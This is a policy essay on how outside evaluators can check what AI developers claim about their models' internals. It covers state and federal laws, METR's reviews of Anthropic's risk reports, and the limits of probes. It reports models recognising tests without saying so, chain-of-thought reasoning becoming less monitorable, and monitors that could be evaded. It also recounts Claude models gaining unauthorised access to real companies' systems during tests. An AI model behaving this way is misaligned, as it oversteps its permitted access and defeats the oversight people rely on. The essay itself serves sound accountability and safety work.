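California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report on its risks. The report must state how far outside evaluators took part, so a developer can comply by reporting that none did. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state. The law's provision on weights requires developers to explain how they protect unreleased ones from theft. New York's RAISE Act, amended to resemble SB 53, adds a state office to oversee developers and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. Both are disclosure laws, and neither requires developers to open a model's activations, gradients or weights to anyone.

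The FRONTIER Act is a bill in the House of Representatives. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes other American proposals for independent audits, private bodies that certify models, a single testing organisation, government approval before release, and evaluators embedded in companies.

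The White House accord, released on 29 September, does not define who qualifies as an outside auditor or evaluator, or what independence requires, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells outside assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the criticism seems fair. OpenAI evidently does not read the accord as requiring access to internals for every assessor, since its November pilot gives that access only to Goodfire.

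An executive order in early June set up a voluntary preview that gives the federal government access to "covered models" before anyone else outside the company. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that a classified threshold determines which models are covered, and that no public account explains what the access involves. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials receive weights or only an early chat interface.

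Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department issued a binding directive requiring Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all customers. An evaluator's agreement with a company offers little protection against such a directive, especially if the evaluator is based abroad or employs foreign staff.

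Defence contracts could become another route to access, because the Pentagon could make access to activations a condition of purchase. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a common way to assess the AI models it uses and to write security requirements for its AI suppliers. Those requirements bind a supplier once they are in its contract, but they concern protecting models from theft and tampering, so they do more to restrict access to weights than to open it. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in its best-known dispute with a supplier, but that dispute was over using the company's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, not over access to their internals.

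### What government testers receive by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models by agreement and cannot compel a developer to take part. In 2024 CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release.

The public record describes access to safeguards in more detail than access to internals. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the two bodies several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores, design details, and known weaknesses. This let the testers look for gaps much more efficiently than with the public product. The testers sometimes had far less time than the Code recommends, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These accounts don't mention activations or gradients. The UK institute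 could probably make good use of them, since it built vLLM-Lens and has run probes on open-weight models.

RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. Companies may well voluntarily give more access to a body that cannot punish them. But a company can end that access, so the testers have a reason to avoid upsetting it. The EU's cybersecurity agency has also been offered voluntary access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

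### Researchers without a contract

None of these laws gives an independent researcher a right to a closed model's internals. Article 92 helps only experts the Commission appoints. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but not a university researcher who finds the same danger from outside the company.

Measure 3.5 of the Code comes closest to giving independent evaluators legal protection. Signatories promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. Signatories also promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission. Evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing personal data, endangering the public or using their findings to threaten others. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

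The promise appears in a passage about evaluators the company has selected, so it probably does not cover someone who simply buys an API account. Even a selected evaluator would have trouble enforcing a voluntary code in court. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting researchers who test AI models for bias and other harms from the ban on bypassing digital locks. A company can also close a researcher's account for breaking its terms of use. Researchers who want secure legal footing for work on internals therefore have a strong reason to use open-weight models, whose licences usually permit such work.

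### Should the law name activations and weights?

The best argument for a legal requirement is that voluntary access depends on the company under examination. The company can refuse, leave out a model it doesn't want examined, or withdraw a feature that evaluators relied on, as OpenAI is doing with fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues expect that with deeper access, evaluators would miss fewer dangerous abilities and their conclusions would be more credible to governments and the public. RUSI adds that a shared standard would help companies too. A developer negotiating alone with a powerful government is in a weak position to refuse unreasonable demands, and an agreed standard would give it grounds to do so.

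The main argument against requiring particular signals by law is that the methods for using them are still weak. A 2025 law requiring an activation-based lie detector would have mandated a weak test, because such detectors do badly on unfamiliar kinds of lies. A company could also comply with a rule requiring access to activations by supplying them from one unhelpful layer for a week.

A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology says the law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Mandatory access also costs money, takes staff time and increases the risk of leaks. These burdens matter more for a small developer than for Google.

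These objections are good reasons not to require a particular test, but weaker reasons not to require access. The EU's detailed rules largely avoid the problem because they tie access to the purpose of the evaluation and allow up to the level of access that employees have. They will not need rewriting if a better method replaces probes. A similar rule for independent evaluators could require any developer that relies on internals to support a safety claim to give its evaluators the same signals and enough time to use them. Developers would then have some incentive to rely on internals less. A regulator would have to watch for that, perhaps by asking each company which internal measurements it made but left out of its safety case.

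## Whether outsiders can check what developers say about their models' internals

Developers now publish findings about their models' internals, sometimes to reassure readers and sometimes to warn that a safety test may be misleading. Outsiders usually can't reproduce these findings, even when the method is public.

### What it would take to repeat a finding

Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview often recognised tests without saying so is one of the better documented examples. The table shows what another group would need to repeat the measurement.

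| Needed | Available to outsiders? |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's weights, or an interface that returns its activations | No |
| A natural language autoencoder trained on Mythos Preview | No, only ones for several open-weight models |
| Code for training an autoencoder | Yes |
| The test conversations | Some examples |

Rerunning Anthropic's tool on Anthropic's conversations would mainly catch mistakes in the calculation. A group with access to the activations could also examine the turns that Anthropic called ambiguous. Including all the ambiguous turns would raise the share of turns counted as awareness from 7.6% to 17%.

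According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that someone who reads Astra's reasoning is less likely to notice a problem. This claim is also hard for outsiders to check, even though it doesn't involve activations. To repeat the comparison, they would need both models' raw reasoning, the tasks and the monitor. OpenAI's customers get only summaries of the reasoning, which could hide a difference between the models or create one.

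Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, describes a similar trend in Claude. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If outsiders can switch off the hidden reasoning, they could test this roughly by asking for immediate answers to hard problems.

These two findings reflect badly on the companies' own products, so they are fairly easy to believe without a check. Lindsey's team does have some interest in the conclusion, because its tools become more useful when written reasoning reveals less. Still, outsiders have more reason to check claims that a model is safe.

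### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment roughly means a model acting on aims that its developers did not intend. Three of the argument's eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing; that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed; and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment.

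A reader can doubt some of these claims and still accept the conclusion. If a model could not do much damage unnoticed, the conclusion depends less on whether training gave the model the right aims.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, took roughly this position for METR. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

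Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the public version gave too favourable an impression of the monitoring, and readers could not have known this without the review.

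METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic will weaken as models improve. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the case for its safety has to depend on its alignment and safeguards, where METR found Anthropic's evidence least convincing. Interpretability could help most with alignment, for example by showing whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. In its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly on this point, warning that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. Anthropic's August report lists the same possibility among its limitations.

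Jurkovic and colleagues could not resolve the question. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. They could therefore judge whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusions, but could not repeat the measurements. Anthropic could veto the review, but it requested no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

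METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 a month earlier also did not settle the question. METR (2026) had API access for ten business days and studied how much the model might speed up AI research. Its summary does not assess the model's alignment.

### Partial remedies

Outsiders can check a method on an open-weight model if the developer publishes enough of the method. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes the J++ lens, a tool that reads out concepts a model represents at its middle layers. An earlier version averaged gradients from many positions in a text, and some were noisy enough to spoil the average. The J++ lens clusters the activations at each layer, computes a separate average for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each average. In practice, it mostly discards the clusters that give poor results.

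Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code and the trained lenses, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. Anyone can now look for cases where the lens gives a wrong or misleading answer. This is useful because they present the work as an early result, comparable to remarks at a lab meeting. Someone with access to Claude's internals would still have to validate the lens on Claude.

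Developers could also publish the probes they use on closed models. A simple probe for a model of width 8,192 has 8,193 numbers, so publishing it would reveal very little of the model. Outsiders couldn't run the probe, but if Anthropic published it, or a hash of it, before testing a new model, an evaluator with access could later confirm that staff had not switched to a probe that gave a more convenient result.

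Publishing the test prompts would help more people, since anyone with an API account could see how the model responds to them. Later models might be trained on published prompts, so a developer could publish half and reserve the rest for outside evaluators, who could check whether the two halves give similar results.

A second team inside the company can rerun the original measurement on the original model, which outsiders can't do. Anthropic used such a team when it wrote its first sabotage risk report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with an internal review by two other employees and an independent review by METR.

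The internal reviewers still worked for Anthropic, and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit doing it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) provided a further check, because METR received the unredacted internal review as well as drafts of the main report. An internal team is more likely to be frank if it knows an outsider will read its criticism in full.

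Audit reports can also state exactly what access the auditors had. Jurkovic and colleagues did this at the top of their review, so readers can see that it was not a test of the models. To judge a finding about internals, readers would also need to know which checkpoint the evaluators examined, which layers they could read, who chose the prompts, and especially whether the evaluators ran the tool themselves or received its results from the developer.

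### How much shared internals would prove

Access would let outsiders check whether a developer had reported its measurements accurately. Accurate measurements would not necessarily show that a model is safe, and the people who build the tools are cautious about drawing that conclusion. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

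Anthropic's team has also moved away from its original priority of fully explaining how neural networks work, and now concentrates on safety research that could be useful within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), after publishing negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Since two of the leading teams no longer count on a complete explanation of how a model works in the near future, auditors have little reason to expect one from a developer.

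Both teams still think partial methods can be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda's first example is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Presumably even he had to rely on Anthropic's account, since the model belongs to a competitor.

Outside the companies, the UK AI Security Institute's experiments on lie detection and sandbagging give similar reasons for caution about probes.

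The tools' unreliability matters most when they find nothing. Suppose that an evaluator thinks there is a probability p that a model has a serious hidden flaw. A test detects such flaws with probability s and gives a false alarm on a sound model with probability f. If the test finds nothing, the probability of a flaw becomes

P(flaw | clean result) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If a model has a 5% chance of containing a flaw and a test wrongly flags 5% of flawless models, a clean result from a test that catches 95% of flaws lowers that chance to 0.3%. The chance falls to 2.2% if the test catches 60% of flaws, and only to 4.7% if it catches 10%. Nobody knows how likely a test is to catch a flaw that arose naturally in a closed frontier model. Auditing games provide estimates for planted flaws, which may be easier or harder to find.

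A warning from the tools can be more useful because people can investigate it. Anthropic's staff did this when they traced Claude Opus 4.6's answers in the wrong language to faulty training data. The tool did not need to be right every time, since the staff had another way to check its output.

Information about training can also change how far evaluators should trust other evidence. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, covers several unflattering disclosures in the August report, including that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure during training. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that a grader likes, so evaluators should be less reassured when its chain of thought looks innocent. An outsider would have struggled to discover this by testing the finished model. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it, but readers can't tell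 whether it left out anything worse.

### Who does the checking

In the September essay committing Anthropic to embed evaluators, Dario Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

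The criticism of METR's independence relies partly on METR's own disclosures. METR had written that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the same rules applied to it. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but the criteria cover social ties less well.

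Outside evaluators' personal and professional ties to developers are a problem, but they are hard to avoid at present. People who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them have often worked at the companies that build them or know people who work there. Excluding all of these people would leave evaluators who were more independent but easier to mislead. Publishing the ties helps, and so does having several groups examine the same claim, especially if some have no such ties.

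The complaint about staffing is somewhat weaker than it was in September, because METR now has six people at Anthropic and a good deal of new funding. But the same few organisations still do much of the published work. METR's 2026 publications include several reviews of Anthropic's reports, pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and exercises inside both companies. If METR tends to overlook some kind of problem, it could miss that problem at every company it visits.

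Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. Bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas METR works at Anthropic with the company's permission. If METR calls the evidence in a risk report inadequate, Anthropic is not obliged to delay a model or produce better evidence. Diakopoulos makes the more general point that audits do not guarantee accountability, because regulators, citizen groups or customers still have to understand the findings and act on them. This will be harder when the most important evidence is secret, because the company can dispute the conclusion and nobody else can examine the evidence behind it.

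### The case for a few trusted evaluators

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it gives selected evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions. It says it wants these evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. On this view, a few people who can see the unpublished evidence serve the public better than thousands with ordinary API access.

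The record so far supports much of this. METR learned about the weaker monitoring from examples no customer could have seen. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found new vulnerabilities.

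Preparing for an outside evaluation can reveal what a developer's own review missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and Anthropic found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

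In those incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Interpretability might help investigators find out whether the model still represented the situation that way when it broke into a real system. Lindsey says that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. To check Anthropic's answer, an outsider would need the transcripts and the exact model versions, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. An embedded evaluator might get these, but Anthropic is very unlikely to release them to everyone.

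A few evaluators with deep access to a closed model are probably more useful for checking claims about it than many with little access. They still depend on the wider group, whose tests on open-weight models provide much of the published evidence on how often a probe that finds nothing has missed a real problem.
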